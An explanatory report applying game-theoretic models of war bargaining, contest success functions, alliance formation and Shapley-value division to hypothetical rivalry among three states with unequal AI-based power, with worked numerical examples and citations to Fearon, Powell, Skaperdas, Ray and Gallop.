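# Bargaining among three or more AI powers, and coalitions against a leader

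## What is bargaining leverage in the shadow of war?

In the study of international conflict, bargaining leverage is the share of a disputed prize that a state can expect in a settlement because of what it would get by fighting. The prize may be land, terms of trade, or the rules for a new technology. A state that would do well in a war can have leverage without fighting one, because its rivals know it can reject poor terms and so offer better ones.

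Artificial intelligence could make a state more powerful by improving its weapons and military planning and by helping it break into an enemy's computer networks. Faster economic growth may matter more in the long run, since it pays for everything else. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an extreme case in which the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might outgrow the rest of the world, invent decisive new weapons or undermine its rivals' ability to answer a nuclear attack. The essay puts the chance that such a state would gain a decisive advantage above one half, but offers no calculation. In late 2026, the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind, and a few developers elsewhere, such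 as Mistral in France, are further back. It is uncertain how much military or economic power a lead of some months confers.

In this report, the leader is the state with the most AI-based power, the second power is its nearest rival, and the third power is a weaker state or bloc that can take either side. A middle power, such as France or Japan, has real economic or technical weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI on its own. Several middle powers together could act as the third power. Political scientists say a state balances when it joins others against the strongest or most threatening state, and bandwagons when it joins that state instead. A third power's choice between balancing and bandwagoning can change what the leader gets, but the explanation starts with bargaining between two sides.

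### War as a costly lottery

The standard two-sided model in political science comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with known probability p, and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting also reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, so war is a costly lottery. On average, A gets p − c_A from fighting, and B gets 1 − p − c_B.

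Those two amounts add up to less than 1 because the costs of war have been subtracted. A peaceful division distributes the whole prize, so some division must leave both states better off than war would. A prefers peace if its share is above p − c_A. B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. The shares between those two points form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both states prefer to war. Its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31.

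The costs in this model are relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war even if it would lose few soldiers. The argument holds however lopsided the odds are. If p is 0.95, the range lies close to 1.

The bargaining range limits the possible settlements but doesn't determine which one the two sides reach. That depends largely on which side can leave the other to either accept its terms or fight. If A can seize part of the prize and leave B with that choice, A takes p + c_B, the most B will accept without fighting. If B can make a single final offer, it gives A only p − c_A and keeps everything that peace saves. If they split the savings evenly, A gets p + (c_B − c_A)/2. When their war costs are also equal, each side's share equals its chance of winning.

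Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of economic models, examine settlements in which two sides divide the prize according to their chances of winning a war. Such a settlement avoids the destruction of fighting but doesn't reduce spending on weapons. If both sides are indifferent to risk and expect to settle this way, they arm just as heavily as they would if they expected a war, because each extra weapon still increases a side's share.

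### From power to odds

The model takes p as given. Economists most often derive it from the two sides' power with a ratio formula, in which a side with power X beats a side with power Y with probability X^a / (X^a + Y^a). The exponent a, called decisiveness, measures how strongly superior power decides wars. A side with twice its opponent's power wins two times in three at a = 1 and eight times in nine at a = 3. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that the stronger side's probability of winning approaches 1 as the exponent grows without limit.

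Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, uses "offense dominance" to mean much the same thing as decisiveness. Decisiveness can affect more than the division of a single prize. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concluded that a system of rivals with no ruler above them lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every member has enough income to survive.

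In the 1989 article, Hirshleifer also proposed a gap formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' power and a side that commits nothing to the fight still has some chance of winning. He thought this suited wars with places of refuge, poor information and tired victors, while the ratio formula suited something closer to an ideal battlefield. The choice of formula matters if AI makes every side stronger. Suppose that two powers of 45 and 35 both double. Under the ratio formula, the odds don't change. Under the gap formula, with a constant of 0.04 taken from Hirshleifer's own examples, the stronger side's chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.69. The ratio formula is standard in the field, though, and extends easily to more than two sides.

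In a hypothetical example, the leader has 45 units of power, the second power has 35 and the third has 20. The total is 100, so each number is also a power share, meaning a state's percentage of the three states' combined power. The prize is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. For now, the third power is absent. Its 20 units are left out of the sum because the ratio formula assumes that a fight between two parties depends only on what those two have, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain.

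| | Decisiveness a = 1 | Decisiveness a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Value of war to the leader | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Value of war to the second power | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Bargaining range (leader's share) | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.63 to 0.73 |

With equal costs and an even split, the leader's leverage is 0.56 in one case and 0.68 in the other. Its power is the same in both, so the difference of 12 points of the prize comes entirely from the degree to which power decides wars. If war instead cost the leader 0.02 and the second power 0.08, an even split at a = 1 would give the leader 0.59 rather than 0.56, because peace would be worth more to its rival.

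If the leader believed that a was 3 and the second power believed that a was 1, the leader would refuse anything under 0.63 and the second power would refuse to let the leader have more than 0.61. They could then find no settlement, even if they agreed exactly on each other's power. This seems a real possibility with AI weapons that nobody has yet used in a major war.

### Why states still fight

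If there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war, an explanation of war has to show why they fail to reach it. Fearon rejects several familiar explanations because they don't do this. For instance, the absence of a world government means that nothing stops states from using force, but it does not by itself explain why they would choose war over such a settlement.

Hidden information is one reason bargaining can end in war. A state knows more than its rival about its own forces and how much it would suffer to win. In the example at a = 1, suppose the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost the second power 0.15, and a 40% chance that it would cost only 0.05. Either kind of opponent would accept a demand for 0.61 of the prize. Only an opponent with high costs would accept a demand for 0.71, and refusal would lead to a war worth 0.51 to the leader. The larger demand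 brings the leader 0.63 on average (0.6 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.51), which is more than 0.61, so a leader that cares only about the average would rationally accept a 40% risk of war.

The second power cannot solve this by announcing that war would do it little harm, because it would announce the same thing if war would do it great harm. Fearon shows that such announcements do not change the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where State Secretary Jagow had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Expensive gestures, such as mobilising troops, are more informative but can bring war closer.

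Sometimes a state has a reason to hide its strength instead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and a better idea of what their own reformed army could do. But telling the Russians how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. AI could make this kind of secrecy worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity, but the algorithms it runs are much harder to observe without spies.

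Hidden information explains the start of wars better than their length. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength well. The theory also fits poorly with the approach of war in 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. In the standard model, a state with full information always prefers satisfying its rival to fighting, whatever concession that requires.

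Powell replaces or supplements it with the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and with no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise not to. States face a similar problem when striking first improves their odds. Suppose the leader in the example wins with probability 0.62 if it strikes first and 0.51 if its rival does. The leader now needs at least 0.57 of the prize to hold back, and the second power will hold back only if the leader takes no more than 0.56. Both would still prefer a peaceful division to war, but any division gives at least one of them a reason to strike first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow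 the range of acceptable bargains and make other problems harder to solve, which would still be a concern if AI favoured the attacker.

An expected change in power can also ruin a bargain. A growing state cannot credibly promise to stay content with today's terms, so its rival may choose preventive war, attacking now because it expects the growing state to be stronger later.

Fearon allowed for a third explanation, that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, though he doubted that it mattered much in practice. Powell argues that this is also a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds they would have in a war. In the example at a = 1, the leader would win the draw with probability 0.56, and each side would avoid the 0.05 loss from fighting. But nothing would force the loser to hand over the prize after the draw. His argument leaves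 two broad explanations of war between rational states, hidden information and commitment problems.

Deterring a rival means paying for arms year after year, a cost that the basic model treats as zero. Powell shows that a state may prefer fighting one war to paying this cost forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government".

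If neither problem arises, the balance of power affects the terms of a settlement but does not prevent one. In the model in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), two states can trade offers indefinitely, with the option of attacking at any point. With full information, bargaining never breaks down, however unequal the states are. With hidden information, war becomes possible when the current division of the prize is far from the likely outcome of a war. A leader holding 0.56 in the example has no reason to fight, but one holding 0.40 would rather go to war for an expected 0.51 than keep its current share. Powell considers the restriction to two states the model's most significant limitation because it omits the coalitions that other states might form to block a bid for dominance.

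## How much does the leader lose when a third power can join either side?

The example now includes the third power, which has 20 units of power to the leader's 45 and the second power's 35. It can fight alongside either rival or stay out, and it chooses whichever option gets it the most. For now, we assume that deals are enforceable, so each state delivers the support or payment it promised. The example's figures are the report's own illustrations, computed from the ratio formula, and don't estimate the power of any real state.

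### When only the third power is for sale

At a = 1, the leader and the third power together have 65 units against 35 and win with probability 0.65. If the third power helps the second power instead, the leader has 45 units against 55 and wins with probability 0.45. The difference of 0.20 is the swing value, which is how much a side's chance of winning changes when the third power fights for it instead of against it. The swing value is the same for both rivals because any increase in one's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

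Each rival will therefore offer the third power up to 0.20 of the prize. If the leader offers 0.10, the second power can offer 0.11 and still gain, and the leader can answer with 0.12. The bidding stops at 0.20, where neither rival is better off winning the third power's support than losing it. The leader keeps 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 if it wins and has the same 0.45 if it loses, while the second power ends up with 0.35 either way. The prize is then split 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, which matches the power shares, and at a = 1 this happens whatever the power shares are. The leader could expect 0.56 against the second power alone, so the third power's arrival lowers its expected share by 11 percentage points.

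At a = 3 the same steps give a very different division. The leader wins with probability 0.86 if the third power helps it and 0.35 if the third power helps its rival. The swing value is therefore 0.51, and the shares are 0.35 for the leader, 0.14 for the second power and 0.51 for the third. The third power is the weakest, yet it gets more than the other two combined. The leader loses almost half of the 0.68 it could expect against the second power alone. Greater decisiveness helps the leader against one opponent but hurts it here, because the other two together have more power than it does. As a grows without limit, whichever rival has the third power's support is certain to win, so the third power can demand the entire prize.

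The leader would give up 0.51 for the third power's help because the third power will otherwise join the second. The leader's chance of winning is 0.86 with the help and 0.35 if the help goes to the second power. It would be 0.68 if the third power stayed out. So the leader gives up 0.18 for the help itself and another 0.33 to keep that help from the second power. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyzes this kind of sale in general. When a buyer would suffer from a rival's purchase, the most a seller can charge that buyer is the value of the thing to the buyer plus the harm the buyer avoids.

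A seller can also collect from several parties without selling to any of them. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. Jehiel and colleagues point out that the United States and Russia had no use for them, but both feared that Ukraine would sell weapons or nuclear material elsewhere. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in US economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, while Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

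In the example, the third power could likewise demand 0.33 from the leader and 0.18 from the second power in return for staying neutral. That comes to 0.51, the same as it would get by taking sides. The totals match because the prize is fixed and one rival's gain is the other's loss. If taking sides would cause the third power any losses, it does better to stay neutral in return for these amounts.

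These figures leave out the losses from war. Suppose again that each state would lose 0.05 in a war, and that the two sides split evenly what they save by avoiding one. The third power's share at a = 3 then falls by 5 points and each rival's rises by 2.5, because the side the third power joins has two members who would lose from a war and the other side has only one.

The choice of formula matters more. Under Hirshleifer's gap formula, with the same constant of 0.04 as before, the swing value is 0.37 and the leader gets 0.40 from the bidding. If AI doubles the power of all three states, the leader gains against the second power alone, as before, but its share under bidding falls to 0.31. This is because the other two states together now outweigh it by 20 units instead of 10. If the gap formula is closer to the truth, AI progress that leaves every power share unchanged could still weaken a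 leader that faces possible coalitions.

### When any pair can make a deal

Under bidding at a = 3, the leader and the second power keep a total of 0.49. If they agreed not to buy the third power's support, the leader would have 0.68 and the second power 0.32. Jehiel and colleagues find the same incentive in their auction, where all the buyers would gain by refusing to take part. But if the others refuse, any one buyer can do better still by buying at a low price. An agreement to refuse holds only if something binds the buyers to it.

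The example assumes enforceable deals, so there is no obvious reason to exclude deals between the two strongest states. They could combine against the third power, and with 80 units against its 20 they would win with probability 0.98. A fair account of the third power's leverage should include this possibility.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, does so by averaging. Suppose the three states join a coalition one at a time, and those that have not yet joined fight against it. Each state's contribution is the amount by which its joining raises the coalition's chance of winning. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over the six possible orders of joining. At a = 3, the contributions are as follows.

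| Order of joining | Leader adds | Second power adds | Third power adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, second, third | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Leader, third, second | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Second, leader, third | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Second, third, leader | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Third, leader, second | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Third, second, leader | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

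The third power contributes its full swing value only when it joins second, after one of its stronger rivals. If it joins first, it faces the other two alone, and if it joins last, they hardly need it. Its average contribution is 0.18, about a third of what it got from the bidding.

The leader's share is 0.52, which is 16 points below the 0.68 it could expect against the second power alone. Under bidding, it loses 33 points. The second power gets 0.30 instead of 0.32, so almost all of the third power's share comes from the leader. At a = 1, the Shapley value gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the same shares as bidding.

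Bidding is the better guide if the two strongest states are too hostile ever to side with each other. The Shapley value fits better if any pair could reach an agreement, but it doesn't describe an actual negotiation. It gives every order of joining the same weight, even though an early pact between the two strongest states would leave the third power with almost nothing. It also doesn't show that a division would survive every coalition that might form against it.

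### A leader that is far ahead

With power shares of 70, 20 and 10, the leader has more power than the other two combined. At a = 3, it beats the second power alone with probability 0.98. That probability falls to 0.93 if the third power joins the second and is 0.98 if it joins the leader, so the third power's swing value is only 0.06. The third power is smaller here than in the first example, but that explains only part of the difference, because the same 10 units would have a swing value of 0.27 between rivals with 50 and 40.

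| Shares at a = 3 | Leader | Second power | Third power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20: third power absent | 0.68 | 0.32 | – |
| 45, 35, 20: bidding | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 45, 35, 20: Shapley value | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 70, 20, 10: third power absent | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |
| 70, 20, 10: bidding | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 70, 20, 10: Shapley value | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The dominant leader loses 5 points under bidding and 3 by the Shapley value, so it has little reason to care which calculation is right. But for a leader with 45 units, the two calculations differ by 17 points.

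Foreign aid in the Cold War followed a similar pattern. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) combines a model of two superpowers competing for the allegiance of smaller states with data on US and Soviet aid from about 1955 to 1985. The largest payments went to countries that the two superpowers could hurt about equally by cutting off trade. Neither superpower gave much to Latin America, where the United States dominated. The weaker superpower has little hope of winning over such a country, so it competes less, and the stronger one has less need to pay. However, the data measure alignment by votes in the United Nations General Assembly, which are much easier for a state to sell than support in a war.

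### What lowers the price

The bidding result is close to the most that a third power could get for its support. It requires two determined bidders, a seller that is indifferent between them, and no other seller nearby. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that the alignment the US bought with aid during the Cold War was worth about five times what it cost. If bidding had driven the price up to the full swing value, the alignment would have been worth only what it cost. Their estimate is rough, because they infer the value of alignment from their own model, but it suggests that smaller states received only a modest part of what their support was worth.

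A third power may dislike one of the bidders. In the Cold War model, each country has a position it would take if nobody paid or threatened it, and it loses something by moving away from that position. Suppose the third power in the a = 3 example wants 0.10 more to join the leader than to join the second power. The leader will still bid no more than 0.51, so the second power can win with 0.41. The second power's share rises from 0.14 to 0.24, the third power's falls to 0.41, and the leader's stays at 0.35. If the third power instead wants 0.10 more to join the second power, the leader wins its support with 0.41 and ends up with 0.45.

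Only the bidder that the third power prefers gets the discount. A leader that the third power dislikes does no worse than in an open auction, since losing the auction already gave it 0.35. The leader can do far better if the third power dislikes the second power instead. Once that dislike is worth more than 0.51, the second power isn't willing to offer enough to win the third power's support. The leader then gets that support for almost nothing and can expect 0.86, more than if the third power did not exist.

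If a bidder disappears, the effect is the same as if the third power extremely disliked it. Meyer and Wesseler used their model to predict that China would respond to the closure of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, by reducing its own aid to most countries. Without US competition, China could buy their alignment more cheaply.

Several third powers may undercut each other. Suppose there are three, each able to supply the same 20 units of support, such as the use of a port, and neither rival can use more than one of them. One seller will be left without a customer, so it cuts its price, and the others have to follow until the price barely covers the cost of helping. Both rivals now get 20 extra units almost free. The leader has 65 units against 55 and wins with probability 0.62, not far below the 0.68 it had with no third powers. It could try to buy all three offers to keep its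 rival from getting any support, but it would pay more than it gained. Denying the second power support would raise the leader's probability of winning by 0.24, but the second power would pay up to 0.24 for any one of the offers, so the leader would have to match that price three times.

The leader can play sellers off against each other because one offer can replace another, not simply because there are several sellers. If two states have 10 units each and a side can use both, their support adds up instead of competing, and each rival would still be willing to give 0.51 for the pair.

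A third power may also have little force to add. Much of a state's power can be useless to an ally because it is far from the fighting or needed at home. At a = 3, a third power that can commit only 10 of its 20 units has a swing value of 0.30. If it can commit only 5, its swing value is 0.16, and the leader keeps 0.59 under bidding.

Finally, both sides will offer less for a promise they don't fully trust. A 1980 study by Sabrosky concluded that only 27% of allies honoured their commitments in war. According to *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), a survey of alliance models, later researchers put the rate nearer 75% after reading the treaties closely and counting only the situations in which an ally had promised to help. If the third power in the example keeps its promise three times out of four and otherwise stays out, the amount it can demand for its support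 at a = 3 falls from 0.51 to 0.38, and the leader's share rises from 0.35 to 0.44.

### When allies can fight over the spoils

We have assumed so far that the third power can make its ally deliver what it promised. If the promise can't be enforced, the two allies must still settle what each of them gets after they defeat their opponent, and the stronger ally has the advantage.

Most formal work on alliances in contests starts from this problem. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, considered three players with fixed strengths competing for one prize. He found that two of them will ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that combined forces count for more than the same forces separately. Bloch writes the condition as f(x + y) > f(x) + f(y), where f converts strength into weight in the contest. For the ratio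 formula, f(x) is x^a, so the condition holds when a is above 1.

At a = 1, an alliance does not improve its members' chances. If the second and third powers join forces against the leader, they win with probability 0.55. If they then fight each other, the third power wins with probability 20/55, so its overall chance is 0.20, the same as in a three-way fight. At a = 3, an alliance does help. In a three-way fight, the leader, the second power and the third power would win with probabilities 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06. If the two weaker powers instead ally against the leader, and fight each other only if they defeat it, their chances rise to 0.54 and 0.10, and the leader's falls to 0.35.

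Skaperdas also found that the two weaker players tend to ally with each other, as they do in the example. The third power's overall chance of winning is 0.10 if it joins the second power and 0.07 if it joins the leader, because the leader would be harder to beat afterwards. The second power's chance is 0.54 if it allies with the third power and 0.32 if it allies with the leader. Tan and Wang (1997), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Rivalry*, independently reached much the same result. They noticed that the strongest player is not always the most likely to win, and in the example the second power becomes more likely to win than the leader.

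The third power gets 0.10, far below the 0.51 it could demand when deals were enforceable. It would get no more if the two allies settled peacefully, so long as they divided the prize according to the odds of a war between them. Everything it loses goes to the second power, and the leader gets 0.35 whether or not deals are enforceable. The leader therefore benefits from its opponents' difficulty in sharing the spoils only if that difficulty stops them from combining.

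*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) uses the ratio formula to study three members of a ruling clique who cannot bind themselves to any deal. Its main example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death, in which Stalin repeatedly allied with some colleagues against others and later turned on his allies. In the model, each member receives its share of power for as long as peace lasts, so the third power in the earlier example would be foolish to give up a safe 0.20 for a 0.10 chance of winning everything. Polborn and Polborn show that such caution becomes more common as decisiveness rises, because the weaker ally becomes less likely to survive a later fight with its partner.

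They also find that this caution can fail. If the second power attacks the leader without consulting the third, the third can no longer choose peace, because whoever wins will attack it next. At a = 3, the third power would slightly prefer to stay out of the first fight, which gives it a 0.105 chance of ending up on top, against 0.102 if it joins. At a = 4, it would join the second power, which raises its chance from 0.05 to 0.07. A second power that expects this has good reason to attack, so a leader cannot count on mistrust between its rivals to protect it when wars are very decisive. But the model omits the costs of war and any chance of buying off an attacker, and its creators don't claim that it settles questions about wars between states.

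Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, are more pessimistic about alliances. In their model, a player's strength depends on how much effort it chooses to put in, and two allies who win must then fight each other for the prize. They found no division of power among three players at which two of them would both want to ally. The player left out always gained when the other two allied against it.

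The case of three equally powerful players shows why. In an all-out fight, each expects 0.22 of the prize after subtracting its effort. If two of them ally, each ally expects only 0.15. By the paper's formulas, the outsider gets 0.41, and the alliance wins 46% of the time despite having two-thirds of the power. Victory is worth only 0.375 to each ally because they must then fight each other, and each is also tempted to leave the effort to its partner. Giving the allies similar goals reduces their loss, but only identical goals eliminate it.

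From this, Esteban and Sákovics conclude that economists should be suspicious of the usual assumption that a group can achieve at least as much together as its members can separately. The Shapley calculation above relies on that assumption. But their contest formula is the a = 1 case, in which Skaperdas would not expect an alliance either. They show that free-riding and the later fight can turn an alliance that would otherwise break even into a losing one, but not that these problems would outweigh the large advantage of combining at a = 3.

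Other models suggest that the answer depends on the kind of contest. Bloch describes a model by Konrad and Kovenock in which the side that spends more always wins. For a range of budgets in which each of the two weaker players has more than half as much as the strongest, the weaker two gain by pooling their efforts, and the strongest player's expected payoff falls to zero. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) lets allies contribute efforts that are not interchangeable. Alliances can form when each ally's effort makes the other's moderately more useful, but not when the efforts are close substitutes or when each is nearly worthless without the other.

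An enforceable agreement to share the winnings also helps alliances form. In earlier work, Esteban and Sákovics found that alliances could form if their members divided the winnings without a second fight, at least when the outsider was much weaker than the two allies together. That finding is of little use to states facing a strong leader. A third power that doubts its partner's promises would do better to demand compensation before the fighting, in a form its partner can't later take back.

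Free-riding probably matters more when the allies have longer to prepare. In a sudden crisis, states fight with the weapons and computing power they already have, so models with fixed strengths are a reasonable guide. Over years of military spending, each member of a coalition can leave the expense to the others, so the leader may face a weaker coalition than its members' resources suggest.

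## Can three powers always find a settlement that all prefer to war?

Two states always have a bargaining range as long as war is costly, but a third state makes a settlement harder to find because two states can join forces against the other. Each state must prefer its share to fighting alone, and each pair must prefer its combined share to fighting the third state together. The settlements that meet all these conditions are called the core. With three states, the core can be empty, which means that under any settlement at least one state or pair would rather fight.

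### When no division is safe

The condition and figures here are this report's own, derived from the ratio formula. The starting assumption is that allies can bind themselves to share what they win.

Let w_i be the probability that state i, fighting alone, beats the other two together, and let c_i be its loss from war. State i expects w_i − c_i from fighting alone, so it will reject any smaller share. The other two states, j and k, together expect 1 − w_i − c_j − c_k from fighting state i. They gain by attacking if their combined share is smaller than that, meaning state i holds more than w_i + c_j + c_k. State i's share must therefore lie between w_i − c_i and w_i + c_j + c_k.

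The three shares must add up to 1, so the three upper limits must add up to at least 1. Each state's cost appears in two of those limits. A safe division therefore exists only if the three chances of winning alone, plus twice the total cost of war, add up to at least 1. When decisiveness is 1 or more, no further condition is needed.

| Power shares | Decisiveness | Sum of the three chances of winning alone | Total war costs needed for a safe division |
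|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | a = 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 45, 35, 20 | a = 2 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 45, 35, 20 | a = 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three equal powers | a = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 70, 20, 10 | a = 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

At a = 1, each state's chance of winning alone equals its power share, so dividing the prize in those proportions is safe even if war costs nothing. At higher values of a, combined forces count for more than separate ones, so the three chances add up to less than 1. A safe division then exists only if the costs of war are large enough to make up the difference.

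In the running example, each state loses 0.05 in a war, a total of 0.15. These losses are large enough to allow a safe division up to a decisiveness (a) of about 1.9, but not at a = 3. At a = 3, the leader can hold at most 0.45 without becoming a target, the second power 0.24 and the third 0.12. These limits add up to about 0.8, so any division of the whole prize gives at least one state more than its limit.

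Suppose the three states start from the Shapley division of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. The second and third powers together hold 0.48 but could expect 0.55 from fighting the leader, so they demand more. If the leader backs down, the new shares might be 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The second power now has too much, because the leader and the third power together hold 0.65 but could expect 0.76 from fighting it. They might force a division of 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, which puts the leader over its limit again and the third power over its own. The bidding result, which gave the third power 0.51, is even less safe once the two strongest states are willing to combine.

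An empty core doesn't make war inevitable. If two of the states sign a binding pact, only two sides remain, and a bargaining range exists between them. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) presents a three-state model with full information in which war is always avoided. But no settlement is secure until two of the states have committed to a pact, and each state has reason to fear being left out.

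Whether a safe division exists depends on the total cost of war, not on who bears it. As in the two-sided model, this cost is measured as a share of the prize's value. A nuclear war would surely cost more than a quarter of almost any prize, so a safe division would exist. That is less certain when the states expect a war to have low costs, or when the prize is so valuable that even heavy losses look small beside it.

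Distrust between allies can also preserve a peace that enforceable pacts would upset. Suppose again that victorious allies divide the prize according to the odds of a war between them. At a = 3, a division of 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06 then becomes safe. The second power would expect 0.49 from attacking the leader with the third power's help, but the third power would expect only 0.05 and would refuse. It would expect just 0.02 from helping the leader attack the second power. The leader would get 0.62 from joining the second power against the third, slightly less than its current 0.64. This protection is weak, however, because the second power would gain so much from attacking the leader that it could easily pay the third power in advance for its help.

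In *Multiple Threats to Peace* (2010), the economist Debraj Ray finds a similar difficulty in conflicts within a country. He assumes full information and payments that everybody can rely on. Society can then buy off any one group that threatens to fight the rest over a divisible prize, such as oil revenue, but it may be unable to buy off every such group at once. By his formulas, if the burden of effort rises with the square of effort and fighting destroys nothing, a group with a tenth of the population can expect about 0.16 of the prize from fighting, after subtracting the burden of its effort. Buying off ten such groups would take about 1.6 times the whole prize. Small groups do so well because each member stands to gain a lot and works harder.

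Ray's general test gives each potential rebel group a weight so that, for each person, the weights of the groups they belong to add up to 1. If such weights exist and every group is small enough to gain by fighting under an equal division, then under any peaceful allocation at least one group would gain by fighting. The three-state condition has the same structure. Each state belongs to two pairs, so each pair gets a weight of one half, which leads to the formula above.

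### Bargaining over a policy

In the core condition, the threat comes from pairs of states that act together. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2017) shows that war can also occur when every state fights for itself. In its model, three states know everything about each other and any agreement they reach is binding, so neither hidden information nor a commitment problem explains the fighting.

The states in Gallop's model choose one policy for all of them, such as how far Iran's nuclear programme may go, rather than dividing a prize. Each policy is a point on a line, and each state is worse off the further the chosen point is from the one it prefers. In a war between two states, each state's chance of winning is proportional to its power, as in the ratio formula at a = 1. The same rule applies to a war among three, in which each state fights the other two. The winner imposes its favourite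 policy, and the fighting harms every state that took part.

Gallop did not want the results to depend on who makes the offer, so he chooses the proposal with a rule that favours peace. If any policies would keep all three states at peace, the rule picks the middle one. Otherwise it picks the policy that the middle state likes best. Each state then simultaneously decides whether to accept the proposal or attack one of the other two. If only two states end up fighting, the third can join or stay out.

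Suppose three equally powerful states prefer policies of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each has a war cost of 0.10. If the state at 0 fought the state at 0.5, the average result would be a policy of 0.25. After adding its war cost, the state at 0 will accept no policy above 0.35. By the same reasoning, the state at 1 will accept no policy below 0.65. No policy meets both conditions, so if the third state always stayed out, every policy would leave at least one state preferring a two-way war.

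| State's preferred policy | Policies it accepts if the third state would stay out | Policies it accepts if the third state would join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.35 | up to 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.65 or more | 0.40 or more |

However, the third state would not stay out. If the states at 0 and 0.5 fought without it, the resulting policy would be 0.75 away from the position of the state at 1, on average. Joining would reduce that distance to 0.50, at a cost of 0.10. The state at 0 must therefore expect a three-way war, which is much less attractive, so it now accepts any policy up to 0.60. All three states accept anything from 0.40 to 0.60, and the rule proposes 0.50. In this symmetric case, all three states would join any war between the other two if each one's cost is below 0.17.

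Gallop sees the same kind of deterrence in the Taiwan Strait. In his reading, China would prefer a war against only Taiwan to any policy that both Taiwan and the United States would accept, but peace lasts because China expects the United States to join the war.

The threat of joining can also fail to prevent war. In one of Gallop's examples, the states prefer policies of 0, 0.1 and 1. The middle state has three times the power of each of the others, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.50, compared with 0.10 for each of the others. The state at 1 would join a war between the other two, and this threat raises the highest policy that the state at 0 will accept from 0.175 to 0.36. But the state at 1 won't accept anything below 0.40, because it can attack the state at 0 knowing that the middle state would lose too much by joining. No policy satisfies both, so war follows. Gallop's historical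 case is Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Israel and Syria each wanted a friendly government there, and Syria could neither deter the invasion nor ignore it.

Raising the cost of war doesn't always make a settlement easier to reach. If the cost to the state at 1 rises from 0.10 to 0.20 in this example, Gallop's formulas imply that it will accept a policy as low as 0.30, down from 0.40. But it will also stop joining wars between the other two, so the state at 0 will go back to refusing anything above 0.175. The gap between what the two states will accept grows from 0.04 to 0.125.

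This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner of a war between two states sets the policy for all three, including the state that never fought. The state at 0 can therefore escape a policy of 0.40 by fighting the state at 0.1, even though both dislike that policy and nearly agree on what should replace it. Real states would rarely have reason to attack a state with such similar preferences to overrule a third.

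Gallop's states also can't pay each other. If they could, the three states in the original example could settle on a policy of 0.1, with the middle state paying the state at 1 a little over 0.30 to accept it. All three would prefer this to war. Disputes over the rules for a new technology may resemble Gallop's model, but states can often trade concessions on such rules for money, market access or something else they want.

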